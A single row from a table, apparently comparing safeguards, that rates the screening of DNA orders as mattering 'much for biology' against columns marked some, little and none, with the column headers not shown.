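| Screening of DNA orders | Much for biology | Some | Little | None |
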